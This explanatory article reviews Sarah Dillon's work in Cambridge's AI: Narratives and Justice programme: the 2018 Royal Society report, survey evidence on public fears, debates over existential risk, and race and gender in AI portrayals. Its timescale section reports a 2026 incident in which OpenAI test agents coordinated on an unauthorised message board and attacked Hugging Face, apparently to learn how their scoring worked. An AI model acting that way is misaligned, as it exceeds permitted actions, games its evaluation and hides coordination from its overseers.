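# Sarah Dillon and the AI: Narratives and Justice programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

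## What the programme was and what Dillon did in it

AI: Narratives and Justice is a research programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), an interdisciplinary centre at the University of Cambridge. Its members study stories about intelligent machines in novels, films, news coverage and advertising, and ask how those stories affect the research, regulation and public reception of AI. Sarah Dillon, a scholar of literature and film in Cambridge's Faculty of English, directed the programme in the academic year 2018–19. Nearly all of the work was collective. The two main publications from those years were a 2018 report, written with the Royal Society, and a 2020 academic book. Dillon was one of the report's seven authors and one of the book's three editors.

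### The institutions and the people

CFI opened in October 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust and partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. In a newsletter piece titled *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Huw Price, then the centre's academic director, counted ten projects. Some were technical, such as work on aligning AI with human values, while the one on narratives was closer to the humanities.

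The AI Narratives project was a joint venture between CFI and the Royal Society, Britain's fellowship of eminent scientists. It grew out of questions raised in 2016 and 2017, when the Society held the first UK public dialogue on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples.

Dillon's background is in English and philosophy. Her faculty page, the University of Cambridge's *Prof. Sarah Dillon*, records eight years of teaching at St Andrews, a move to Cambridge in 2014, and books on the palimpsest as a literary idea and on feminism and film. She also made literary programmes for BBC radio. According to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Sarah Dillon to join Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, she joined the AI Narratives project, then planned to run from 2017 to 2020, as co-lead and senior research fellow.

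Dillon wrote the 2018 report with six others. Stephen Cave was CFI's executive director and is now its academic director. Kanta Dihal, who had written an Oxford doctorate on how people communicate quantum physics, was the project's postdoctoral researcher and coordinator. Claire Craig, the Royal Society's chief science policy officer, led the Society's side of the project. Beth Singler, a research fellow in artificial intelligence at Homerton College, Cambridge, also made short documentary films about AI. Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor were policy advisers at the Royal Society.

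### Workshops, secondment and report

The AI Narratives project consisted mainly of four workshops, which brought together more than 150 people from universities, journalism, government, business and the arts. At the first, on 16 May 2017, participants discussed which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. They saw an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, in which control and its loss were recurring themes in films about AI. At the second, two weeks later, scientists and others who had been through the public arguments over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change described their experiences. The third, in July 2017, was part of CFI's annual conference and drew AI researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and Google DeepMind. The last, on 3 May 2018, presented the findings to practitioners,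 including journalists from the BBC and *The Economist*, a graphic artist and an official from the UK government's digital ministry.

These dates come from the annex to the Royal Society's 2018 report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The Royal Society's press announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), puts all four workshops in 2018, which is wrong for three of them.

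Dillon spoke at every workshop except the second, but she was not yet programme director. According to the centre's profile, *Sarah Dillon*, her secondment from the Faculty of English ran from October 2018 to September 2019, so it began five months after the last workshop. During her year in charge, the Royal Society published the report on 11 December, though it is dated November 2018. The follow-on work outside the English-speaking West also began that year.

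### What counts as an AI narrative

The report follows the literary theorist Mieke Bal in defining a narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that 'tell a ...". An AI narrative is any such portrayal of a machine, or of a hybrid such as a cyborg, to which someone has ascribed intelligence. The report defines intelligence, in the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's phrase, as "the sorts of things that minds can do".

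This covers a very wide range of narratives. The oldest fictional example the authors give is in Homer's *Iliad*, where the smith-god Hephaestus has golden attendants with minds and voices of their own. A factual example is a 2014 newspaper article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history. The article used a science-fiction film, *Transcendence*, as its starting point, so it also illustrates the third term, "narrative ecosystem". The authors use this term for the whole body of fictional and factual narratives, plausible or not, which together influence how people research, receive and regulate AI.

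That last definition includes a causal claim. Evidence that stories about AI exist, and even that a few of them are everywhere, does not show that they change what a laboratory builds or what laws a parliament passes. The authors state early on that narratives do have such effects, and much of the programme's case depends on that being true.

### How far the report can carry an argument

Four people reviewed the report: Zoubin Ghahramani, then chief scientist at Uber; Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist at Oxford; Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics at the London School of Economics; and Amanda Rees, of the sociology department at York. Not all of them were outsiders. Rees had spoken at the fourth workshop, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence names Ghahramani as one of its own researchers in its note on a film about AI. The review was probably less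 demanding than anonymous refereeing at a journal.

The Royal Society report records what people said at the workshops and states that it is not a systematic review of the research. It covers only the English-speaking West, mainly the UK, and notes that its accounts of nuclear power, crops and climate reflect individual experience. Some of its general statements are not backed by counts. For example, it states that the Terminator is the image of choice for many British news outlets in discussions of AI safety, but on the next page it lists a proper study of media coverage among the work still to be done.

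The project's design is also somewhat circular. The report gives three observations that motivated the project: prevalent stories don't match the state of the science, fearful stories are common, and the people who write and appear in the stories lack diversity. The conclusions repeat these observations with more detail and examples. The workshops may well have confirmed them, but the organisers did not design the workshops in a way that could easily have disproved them. It seems fairest to read the report as informed expert opinion with a good research agenda.

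The Royal Society has since archived the project's web page, *AI narratives*, with a notice that the content may not represent the latest thinking or the Society's current position. The notice is not a retraction, but it does mean that one should cite the report as a 2018 document, not as the Society's view today.

### The programme's other projects, and who paid

The *AI: Narratives and Justice* programme was larger than the project with the Royal Society. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) lists two active projects in its description of the programme. AI Narratives covers the Anglophone West, and Global AI Narratives (GAIN) extends the inquiry to other regions. Three more were in development: History of AI, on the politics of intelligent systems since antiquity; AI and Gender; and Decolonising AI, on racial and ethnic injustice in the technology and in how people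 imagine it.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Global AI Narratives* names Dihal as director of GAIN, which was to hold ten regional workshops and produce a report from each. Dillon was co-investigator on the Templeton grant only until May 2019, so the later findings are the work of Dihal and her collaborators. Dihal also went on to lead Decolonising AI, according to the Stavros Niarchos Foundation's *Kanta Dihal*. Dillon had a larger part in AI and Gender, as co-investigator on two small grants and co-author of a June 2019 report proposing research topics. The programme continued after her year as director. The Pulitzer Center's *Maya Indira Ganesh* introduces Ganesh, a cultural studies scholar, as its co-director.

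The Leverhulme grant to CFI paid for Cave, Dihal and Dillon. The best source for the rest of the funding is Cambridge's entry in the public *Impact case study database* for REF 2021, part of the UK's periodic assessment of university research. The entry lists the following grants.

| Funder | Sum | Purpose | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | £175,000 | GAIN | Dihal |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | £174,954 | GAIN | Dihal, with Dillon until May 2019 |
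| Boeing | £92,295 | Public perceptions of autonomous flight | Dillon |
| Economic and Social Research Council | £20,000 | Diversifying AI narratives | Dihal, with Dillon |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | £8,500 | AI and Gender | Dillon as co-investigator |
| Cambridge-Africa ALBORADA fund | £5,000 | GAIN workshop on sub-Saharan Africa | Dillon until July 2019, then Dihal |
| PwC | £3,000 | AI and Gender | Dillon as co-investigator |
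| Royal Society | £2,013 | AI narratives research, 2017–18 | Dillon |

DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, therefore supplied about half of GAIN's main funding. GAIN studies how people picture AI, and DeepMind, which makes AI, benefits when the public trusts the technology. Researchers who depend on its money might find exaggerated fears a more comfortable topic than justified ones, even if nobody asks them to. This field has particular reason to ask about this influence, since the 2018 report lists who benefits from AI narratives, and why, as a topic for future research.

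The timing is evidence against DeepMind's grant having influenced the report, since the grant started in December 2018, when the workshops were over and the report was finished. The report also discloses, in a footnote, that DeepMind supported the Royal Society's public lectures on AI, and it criticises developers who over-promise as well as storytellers who frighten. But DeepMind and CFI had other ties. REF 2021 records that DeepMind shaped a 2018 roundtable on public debate around an essay by Cave and Dihal. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* reports that the company appointed Henry Shevlin, an associate director of CFI who had spoken at the fourth workshop, from May 2026. None of this shows that DeepMind steered a finding. Boeing is a more direct concern for Dillon herself, because it paid for her study of how people perceive pilotless aircraft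 and has an obvious interest in people accepting them.

### The book

Cave, Dihal and Dillon's 424-page *AI Narratives* (Oxford University Press, 2020) is the programme's main scholarly product. It argues that the long history of imagining intelligent machines shapes how people develop, deploy and regulate real ones, which makes these stories a social and ethical issue as well as a literary one.

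Part I runs from antiquity to the start of modernity, with a chapter for each period. For example, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas write on Homer's intelligent machines, and E. R. Truitt on demons and devices before anyone spoke of AI. Part II covers the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, when the stories become much more numerous and the technology develops alongside them. The three editors wrote the introduction together. Dillon also wrote a chapter with Michael Dillon on AI, sovereignty and governance.

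Like the report, the book keeps to the Anglophone Western tradition. Its historical method suits the first half of the thesis better than the second. A literary historian can document what people imagined and when, and show the same hopes and fears returning over many centuries. Showing that those hopes and fears changed how a regulator or an engineer acted takes other evidence, such as interviews, surveys or archives.

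### Dillon's work since

Dillon is now Professor of Literature and the Public Humanities at Cambridge. Her largest project after the secondment was *Storylistening* (2021), a book she wrote with Craig that grew out of the second workshop. The title is their word for using stories alongside other kinds of evidence in public reasoning. They argue that stories can offer new points of view, hold groups together, serve as models of how something works, and help people anticipate the future.

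More recently she has turned to archival research and to Alan Turing, the mathematician whose work laid the groundwork for computing and AI. Her project for a 2024–25 Leverhulme fellowship traces today's AI hype to the speculative rhetoric of the field's founding papers and to what its early researchers read, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sarah Dillon awarded Leverhulme Research Fellowship*. The 2018 report had already called for case studies of individual researchers and pointed to an unpublished Cambridge dissertation on the literary influences behind Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".

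The first large result appeared in July 2026 in *The Review of English Studies*. Dillon transcribed and studied a six-page fragment of a short story that Turing wrote by hand, probably in late 1952 or early 1953, about a scientist who picks up a young man. *Alan Turing's story*, from the University of Cambridge, describes how she compared it with *Hemlock and After*, a novel Angus Wilson published in July 1952. Turing followed one section of the novel closely. The events come in the same order, many phrases are the same or nearly so, and the point of view moves between the two men as it does in the novel.

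This is about as firm as evidence of literary influence gets, because readers can compare the two texts directly. But it concerns Turing's fiction, not his science. Dillon takes up the harder question of influence on his science in *Turing's Literature*, a monograph in preparation, which compares the 1950 paper with Samuel Butler's and George Bernard Shaw's depictions of intelligent machines. A chapter called "What Turing Read" is due in spring 2027.

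## The argument that hype and fear mislead the public

The central argument of the 2018 report is about a gap between the common stories about AI and the technology itself. The authors call this gap a "disconnect" and hold that it does real damage. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Most people know little about how AI works. They form their expectations from the applications they have used and from prevalent narratives about the future.
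2. Those narratives favour machines with human bodies, and futures that are either wonderful or terrible.
3. Such machines and futures take up a very small part of AI research, or are "decades if not centuries away".
4. People therefore hope for and fear the wrong things, which leads to disappointment, poor public debate, bad laws and wasted money.

The last step of the Royal Society report's argument is that hype and false fears do harm. If developers over-promise and the technology doesn't deliver, the public may lose confidence in it and in the people promoting it. Hype can also pull research money into one field at the expense of others. False fears can put people off useful technology and draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions by machine-learning systems, fragile digital infrastructure and loss of privacy. Politicians may then pass bad laws because they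 or their voters believe the stories.

The argument is least precise about regulation. The authors write that false expectations can lead a government to leave an industry alone, which may then grow too slowly, or grow fast in ways that clash with social values. False fears can lead to rules that stifle growth, or to wasted effort on rules that nobody needs. Any of these could happen, but together they cover nearly every outcome, so it is hard to think what would count as evidence against the claim.

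### Bodies, extremes and control

The authors give three reasons why storytellers put AI in human bodies. People in the West tend to regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other minds, including gods and angels, in human shape. The machines also often do work that people used to do, like C-3PO, the translator and diplomat in *Star Wars*, and films need actors. Exceptions include E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which humanity depends on a worldwide system with no body, and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent "Minds" govern a whole society.

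Portrayals of AI also tend towards extremes for ordinary reasons. A perfect world makes for a dull plot, film studios back projects that resemble earlier successes, and newspapers under time pressure use stock pictures. None of this depends on writers misunderstanding AI, so teaching them more about it would probably not change the stories much.

Two of the report's authors sorted the extremes more carefully. For Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

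- Immortality is the hope that AI will give people much longer lives. The matching fear, inhumanity, is that they will lose their identity in the process.
- Ease is a life free of work, and obsolescence is the fear of becoming redundant.
- Gratification means that AI fulfils people's desires. Alienation means that people no longer need each other.
- Dominance is the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, and uprising is the fear that it will turn against them.

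Control links each hope to its fear. A machine that does all the work helps the people who can direct it but threatens those who can't. Cave and Dihal conclude that the hopes are unstable, because the conditions that would fulfil each one could also make the matching fear come true.

Gabriel Recchia, then a researcher at Cambridge, used a different method, analysing film subtitles, and also found that control was a recurring motif. His analysis was shown at the first workshop. In the Royal Society's earlier public dialogue on machine learning, people's sense of control also affected whether they liked a given use of the technology.

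Recchia's approach has the advantage that nobody chose the films to fit the theory. But the 2018 report gives no figures for the result, and losing control is also a theme of many films without robots. To show that the theme is special to AI, one would want to know how often it appears in other genres, such as crime or disaster films. In a computer-assisted study of films depicting AI, Peiro (2025) also found polarised portrayals, in their treatment of place, time and gender.

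Dillon values these stories more than the disconnect argument might suggest. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, a feature on the project, she described science fiction as a vast body of thought experiments about the future, and said it had already explored all the questions people now ask about AI. Both views can be true, since a story can be a good thought experiment and a bad guide to current technology. But a reader who follows Dillon's remark would take *Frankenstein* or *R.U.R.* seriously as a source of questions, while a reader of the disconnect argument might put them aside as distractions.

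### Nuclear power, modified crops and climate change

To show that narratives affect the fate of a technology, the authors turn to the three older public arguments discussed at the second workshop.

Nuclear power is the most detailed of the three examples. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised energy "too cheap to meter". Such excitement led people to expect rapid advances. The technology advanced more slowly than they expected, which affected policy and investment. Opponents were still quoting Strauss decades later. Susannah Odell, a policy adviser who wrote about the project on the Royal Society's blog in 2017, explained that early optimism sets milestones nobody intended, and people then judge the technology by whether it meets them.

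Fear of nuclear technology began with the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the invisible danger of radiation, and it influenced how policymakers assessed the technology's risks and regulated it.

The case shows that a careless promise can do lasting harm to a reputation. It is weaker evidence that stories decided what happened to nuclear power, because the industry also had serious accidents at Windscale in 1957, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Someone who turned against reactors after Chernobyl was reacting to the accident itself. The authors acknowledge that nuclear power has had far more destructive consequences than AI.

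Some workshop participants thought the fear had done some good by pushing people in the industry to build safety into their working culture. The authors accept this and conclude more generally that extreme fear can lead people to consider safety early. This is a large concession, because if frightening stories made nuclear engineers more careful, they might do the same for AI developers, and calmer stories would then have a drawback.

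The authors also reject trying to control public narratives, which they call "neither achievable nor desirable". They recommend a wider range of stories and storytellers, more honesty about uncertainty, and more public dialogue. The Royal Society's press release, by contrast, called for more diverse portrayals of AI in order to "secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". That aim assumes the technology will deserve the confidence, which the authors do not try to show.

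Supporters of genetically modified crops spoke of vitamin-enriched rice and plants that could survive drought. Critics asked who was developing the crops and who would profit, and the debate widened to include globalisation, corporate power and the legacy of colonialism. Others worried about genes spreading between plants. The paper concludes that a technology can become a "lightning rod" for broader concerns, which draw debate away from its actual risks and benefits. But those risks and benefits surely include who owns the technology and who gains from it. A person could understand the genetics perfectly and still object to a few companies controlling the food supply, so this case fits poorly with a theory about misinformed publics.

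The climate case is mostly about language and time. Climate scientists and newspaper readers understand terms such as "unlikely" and "low confidence" differently, and opponents can use admissions of uncertainty to question scientists' credibility. Effects that are decades away can also leave people feeling powerless or uninterested. The authors advise using clear models that show the uncertainties and the consequences of different choices.

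### What people know about AI

Soon after the report came out, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, who were members of the centre, tested the claim about public ignorance. *Scary Robots* (2019) presents their survey of 1,078 people from an online panel that the market research firm GfK ran for the BBC, with answers weighted to represent the UK population. About 85% said they had heard of AI. Of the 622 people who described it in their own words, 42% gave a plausible description of computers doing things like learning or deciding, which was better than the researchers had expected. A quarter mentioned robots, and 7.7% expressed anxiety, sometimes in a single word such as "creepy", although they had been asked only what AI is.

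The researchers then presented the four hopes and four fears as separate scenarios, in random order. They used ten-point scales for feelings and likelihood, and counted only the three points at either end as "concerned", "excited" or "likely".

| Scenario | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
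| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease: computers do more daily tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: we rely on machines too much and they replace people | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation: we prefer AI to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
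| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

The results support the report's account of the public mood. Six of the eight scenarios caused more concern than excitement, including two that Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. The results give less support to the idea that films had badly confused people. Respondents ranked easier daily life and smarter weapons as the most likely outcomes, with eternal life and machine-like bodies well below them, which is fairly sensible.

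The survey cannot show where any of these views came from. Respondents said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, which doesn't distinguish a *Terminator* film from a news item or a chat at work. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, which Cave and colleagues rightly say is too few to draw conclusions from. They also admit that the obsolescence scenario overlapped with alienation because its wording mentioned relationships as well as jobs.

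Nearly 62% of respondents also disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and many gave a reason unrelated to fiction: companies and politicians never listen to people like them.

Far more people can now judge AI from first-hand experience. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 97% were at least aware of AI and that 59% had used generative AI, which produces text or images, in the previous three months. Among the users who answered online, three-quarters used it at least weekly.

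*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports that only 17% of 1,189 adults surveyed in early 2024 said they could explain AI in detail, though another 63% thought they could explain it partly. The first step of the 2018 report's argument therefore still holds as a statement about technical knowledge. But more than a billion people now use AI, so personal experience, the report's other source of expectations, probably shapes those expectations much more than it did in 2018.

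People also report fairly practical worries about AI. In the DSIT survey, 74% thought inaccurate information was a risk, 69% chose privacy and security, 64% false or misleading information and 63% job losses. Respondents picked from a list, which favours the risks on it, but their answers are close to the present-day problems that the 2018 authors feared the public would overlook.

Fear of AI in Britain hasn't faded as people have got used to the technology, as it should have if it came mainly from ignorance and science fiction. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 52% of 2,055 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. It also reports that 42% deliberately limit their use. Generation Z, the youngest adults, were more likely than older generations to use AI regularly, but they also saw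 more risks than benefits and were more likely to cut back.

The most common reason for limiting use was concern about data privacy and security, and the second was a preference for working in the usual way. This doesn't look much like the nuclear pattern of hype followed by disappointment. Doubts about accuracy may come partly from over-promising, but a few wrong answers can also raise them in people who never believed any grand claims.

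### The 2018 timescale

The third step of the argument has aged worst. The authors said that much of what the prevalent narratives describe was decades or centuries away, and in the climate case they added that human-like AI may never be possible. They did not say which stories they meant. Robots that pass for people, like those in *Westworld*, are still fiction, but loss of control, the theme found in both the films and the public dialogue, is no longer only a concern for the distant future.

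In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had received impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

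This was far from an uprising. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the activity died down after many of their runs ended. Still, hundreds of them had acted together against their operators' intentions, less than eight years after the report. The agents had no bodies, so the authors were right that the Terminator is a poor picture of AI. The authors had suggested bees and ants as better models for intelligence spread across many units, and that comparison turned out to be more accurate.

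The timescale matters because the argument that false fears crowd out real problems requires knowing which fears are false. The main reason the report gives for calling a fear false is that the feared technology is remote or implausible.

Even a correct estimate of decades would not have justified dismissing the risk. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

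An obvious objection is that this principle could forbid almost anything, since one can always imagine a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Such estimates are rough, but they are much too high to dismiss on Price's principle.

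Price, the centre's former academic director, spoke at the project's third workshop, so this disagreement exists within the centre. Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have also argued that near-term and long-term concerns should be considered together, because decisions made now may limit people's later choices.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many specialists believe that dramatic fears about AI draw attention away from its present harms. Several of those interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories, including talk of superintelligence, distract the public from what current systems can do. However, agreement among experts does not establish how these stories affect the public.

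Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, measured this in three online experiments in 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 participants, most in the United States and some in the UK. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

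Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of how capable AI was of causing such harms by 0.18 points. The only real hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce this result. In every group, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

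This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who worry about extinction stop worrying about bias. It doesn't settle the version in the 2018 report, which is also about regulators' time and research budgets. Participants can rate every risk highly, but a minister has limited time to divide between bills. The experiments also tested only a handful of headlines, so they may not capture the effect of decades of exposure to the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. On the University of Zurich's news site, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

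Other evidence suggests that stories of extinction influence the public less than the report warned. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The public also seems to want several kinds of protection at once. In the DSIT survey, 80% agreed that legislation is needed to make AI systems safer, and 71% that it is needed to reduce bias.

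The best defence of the report is that its concerns about bias, privacy and corporate control never depended on the timescale. When the project presented its findings, Dillon's examples were of harm that had already happened: Google's photo app labelling a picture of a Black woman as a gorilla in 2015, and a Microsoft chatbot posting racist and sexist tweets in 2016. The report also predicted that undramatic uses of AI would be harder to turn into compelling stories. A national survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, described in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025), gives this some support. While 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, only 18% knew about the use of AI in decisions about welfare benefits.

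The comparison with modified crops is also sound. The authors noted that people feared a few powerful companies or countries would control AI, and the events of July 2026 make that fear look reasonable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

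## Whose stories are told: gender, race and world regions

The programme's second complaint about AI stories is that they are unfair. The workshop participants spoke of "narrative injustice", which the Royal Society report divides into three problems:

- Some groups are less likely to have written the prevalent narratives.
- Some groups are less likely to appear in them as protagonists.
- The narratives may repeat stereotypes or other biases.

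These problems can occur separately. For example, a film written by a woman can still be full of stereotypes. The report has no count of who writes AI stories or who stars in them, so its evidence is mostly examples of the third problem.

The authors also see a practical problem. If a community cannot spread its own stories, other people may never hear its ideas about what AI could be good for.

### *Ex Machina*

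The main example of gender stereotyping is *Ex Machina*, Alex Garland's 2014 film. The head of a technology company has built a robot, Ava, with the face and figure of a young woman. He brings in Caleb, one of his programmers, to decide whether she has a mind like a human's. The authors object that the film leaves this question to a man who is not an expert, and whose employer chose him because he would find Ava attractive.

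That is a fair account of the set-up, but it leaves out the ending. Ava works out what Caleb wants, uses him to escape and leaves him locked inside the building. He ends up there because his attraction to her makes him a poor judge. A writer can show men treating a woman as an object in order to criticise them. Dillon later credited Shaw with doing this in *Pygmalion*, and Garland seems to deserve some credit too.

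An advertisement for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, is a better example. A mother sets up the device to give the father parenting advice, then leaves him alone with their child. The advertisers presented this picture of family life without questioning it.

### The white plastic robot

On race, the report's main example is the stock image of a robot as a white plastic man with Caucasian features, which it links to the old racist idea that white people are more intelligent. *The Whiteness of AI* (Cave and Dihal, 2020) argues this more fully, using "White" for the ethnicity and "white" for the colour.

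Cave and Dihal note that white actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, Ava and the android replicants of *Blade Runner*, and voice the bodiless AIs in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Her*. They know of only one Hispanic robot in American fiction, although about 18% of Americans are Hispanic. That robot, Bender in the cartoon *Futurama*, has a white voice actor.

The evidence from stock images is weaker. When Cave and Dihal searched Google for "artificial intelligence" in April 2020, only four of the top pictures showed human hands or humanoid robots, though the hands and robots in all four were white. One might also object that robots are shown in white plastic because household appliances are often made of it.

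Other researchers have partly answered this with experiments. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of a robot to match Black and White skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race that matched its colour, and only 7% to 20% said that race did not apply. Asking about a robot's race invites people to find one, but Strait and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting comments that people had written freely about videos of three androids. The Black and East Asian androids each received more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the White one. So people carry racial prejudice over to machines, at least to very human-looking ones.

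Cave and Dihal offer three explanations for the whiteness of AI. The simplest is that white designers treat their own appearance as the default. They think this explanation is incomplete, because the same industries have often made aliens non-white, such as Ming the Merciless, the East Asian-looking tyrant in *Flash Gordon*. The second is that white Westerners have long claimed intelligence, professional status and power for themselves, and so picture a superior machine as a superior white person. The third is that a white robot servant lets its owner imagine a life of ease without the women of colour who do much of the domestic work that gives richer people their leisure.

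The comparison with aliens is clever but has a simpler explanation. Aliens come from elsewhere, so writers make them foreign, whereas the robots in these films are usually built at home by people who look like the leading actors. The servant theory is the most speculative, because Cave and Dihal have no direct evidence of what designers or audiences want. They acknowledge that their methods are interpretive and that all three explanations need more research.

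Cave and Dihal also suggest three harms. Portraying machines as white may reinforce the prejudice that produced the portrayal, including in hiring. People may defer even more to automated decisions about marginalised groups if they picture the system as white, though Cave and Dihal present this as speculation. Public debate may also focus on threats to white-collar professionals when poorer people have more to lose.

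Park (2021) responded in *More than Skin Deep* by asking for more attention to gender and to the many forms that whiteness takes. Films are also more varied than their leads suggest. *Ex Machina*, for example, has a second important robot, Kyoko, who looks Japanese. In *Race and AI*, their reply to Park, Cave and Dihal argue that portrayals can be varied without being diverse, because white characters get a wide range of roles while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. Kyoko, a silent servant, fits that description well.

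### Why the range is narrow

The Royal Society report gives social, economic and literary reasons for the lack of variety. Women and people of colour in Western societies find it harder to be heard. They may lack training, money or access to influential platforms, which affects the quality of their work and the size of its audience. Few influential stories seem to be written for them, so they may take less interest in a technology that affects their lives.

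The economic reason is that studios tend to copy past successes. The director Lana Wachowski has complained that "originality cannot be economically modelled". But studios will also copy an unconventional film if it succeeds, and services such as Netflix have made it easier for low-budget productions to find a large audience.

The literary reason is that engaging utopias are notoriously hard to write, because stories need conflict. Banks got round this in his Culture novels by setting much of the action at the edges of his utopia, where its agents meddle in less happy societies.

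This helps to explain why so many AI stories are gloomy, but not why the robots are white or the heroes male, since a disaster is just as exciting with a Black woman in the lead. If the authors are right about narrative injustice, its causes must be mainly social and economic, and funders and studios can address those. There seems to be no shortage of willing storytellers. Nearly 200 people applied to Data & Society's *Storytelling Workshop* (2021), on everyday life alongside data-driven systems, and 15 were featured.

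### Dillon's work on gender

On 20 February 2019, during Dillon's year as director, the centre held a workshop on AI and gender with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which does research on data and AI in the public interest. After seventeen ten-minute talks, the participants split into four groups to suggest new research. Collett and Dillon (2019), in *AI and Gender*, developed the results into four proposals:

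1. Use gender theory to examine how ideas about gender and race get into the design of robots and digital assistants, and where nobody should use AI at all.
2. Analyse how laws and policies on data, design and labour affect gender equality.
3. Investigate biased datasets and write guidelines for particular uses, especially in policing, health and finance.
4. Find out what affects diversity in scientific education and the AI workforce, and how to build a culture that lasts as well as better numbers.

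Only the first is close to the study of stories, and some of the strongest evidence concerns the third. Collett and Dillon cite Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of facial recognition, in which the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Unrepresentative data could produce such a gap even if stories had no influence.

They are less convincing when they compare AI's repetition of the same process to the philosopher Judith Butler's theory that people create gender by repeating social performances. Any computer program repeats instructions, including programs that have nothing to do with gender.

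### The Eliza effect

Dillon's later essay, *The Eliza Effect and Its Dangers* (2020), is closer to literary criticism. It starts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition of the Eliza effect as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer strings together. The effect is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. ELIZA held typed conversations, often by turning what the user had written into a question.

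Hofstadter thought that AI researchers encouraged the effect inadvertently, by describing their programs too generously. Dillon argues that they do it deliberately. She cites his admission that all AI researchers want to brag about their programs and benefit from ambiguous descriptions. She adds that debunking can also be hype, since it makes the debunker's own research look more sober. This evidence establishes a motive, but researchers can benefit from a vague description without planning to mislead anyone.

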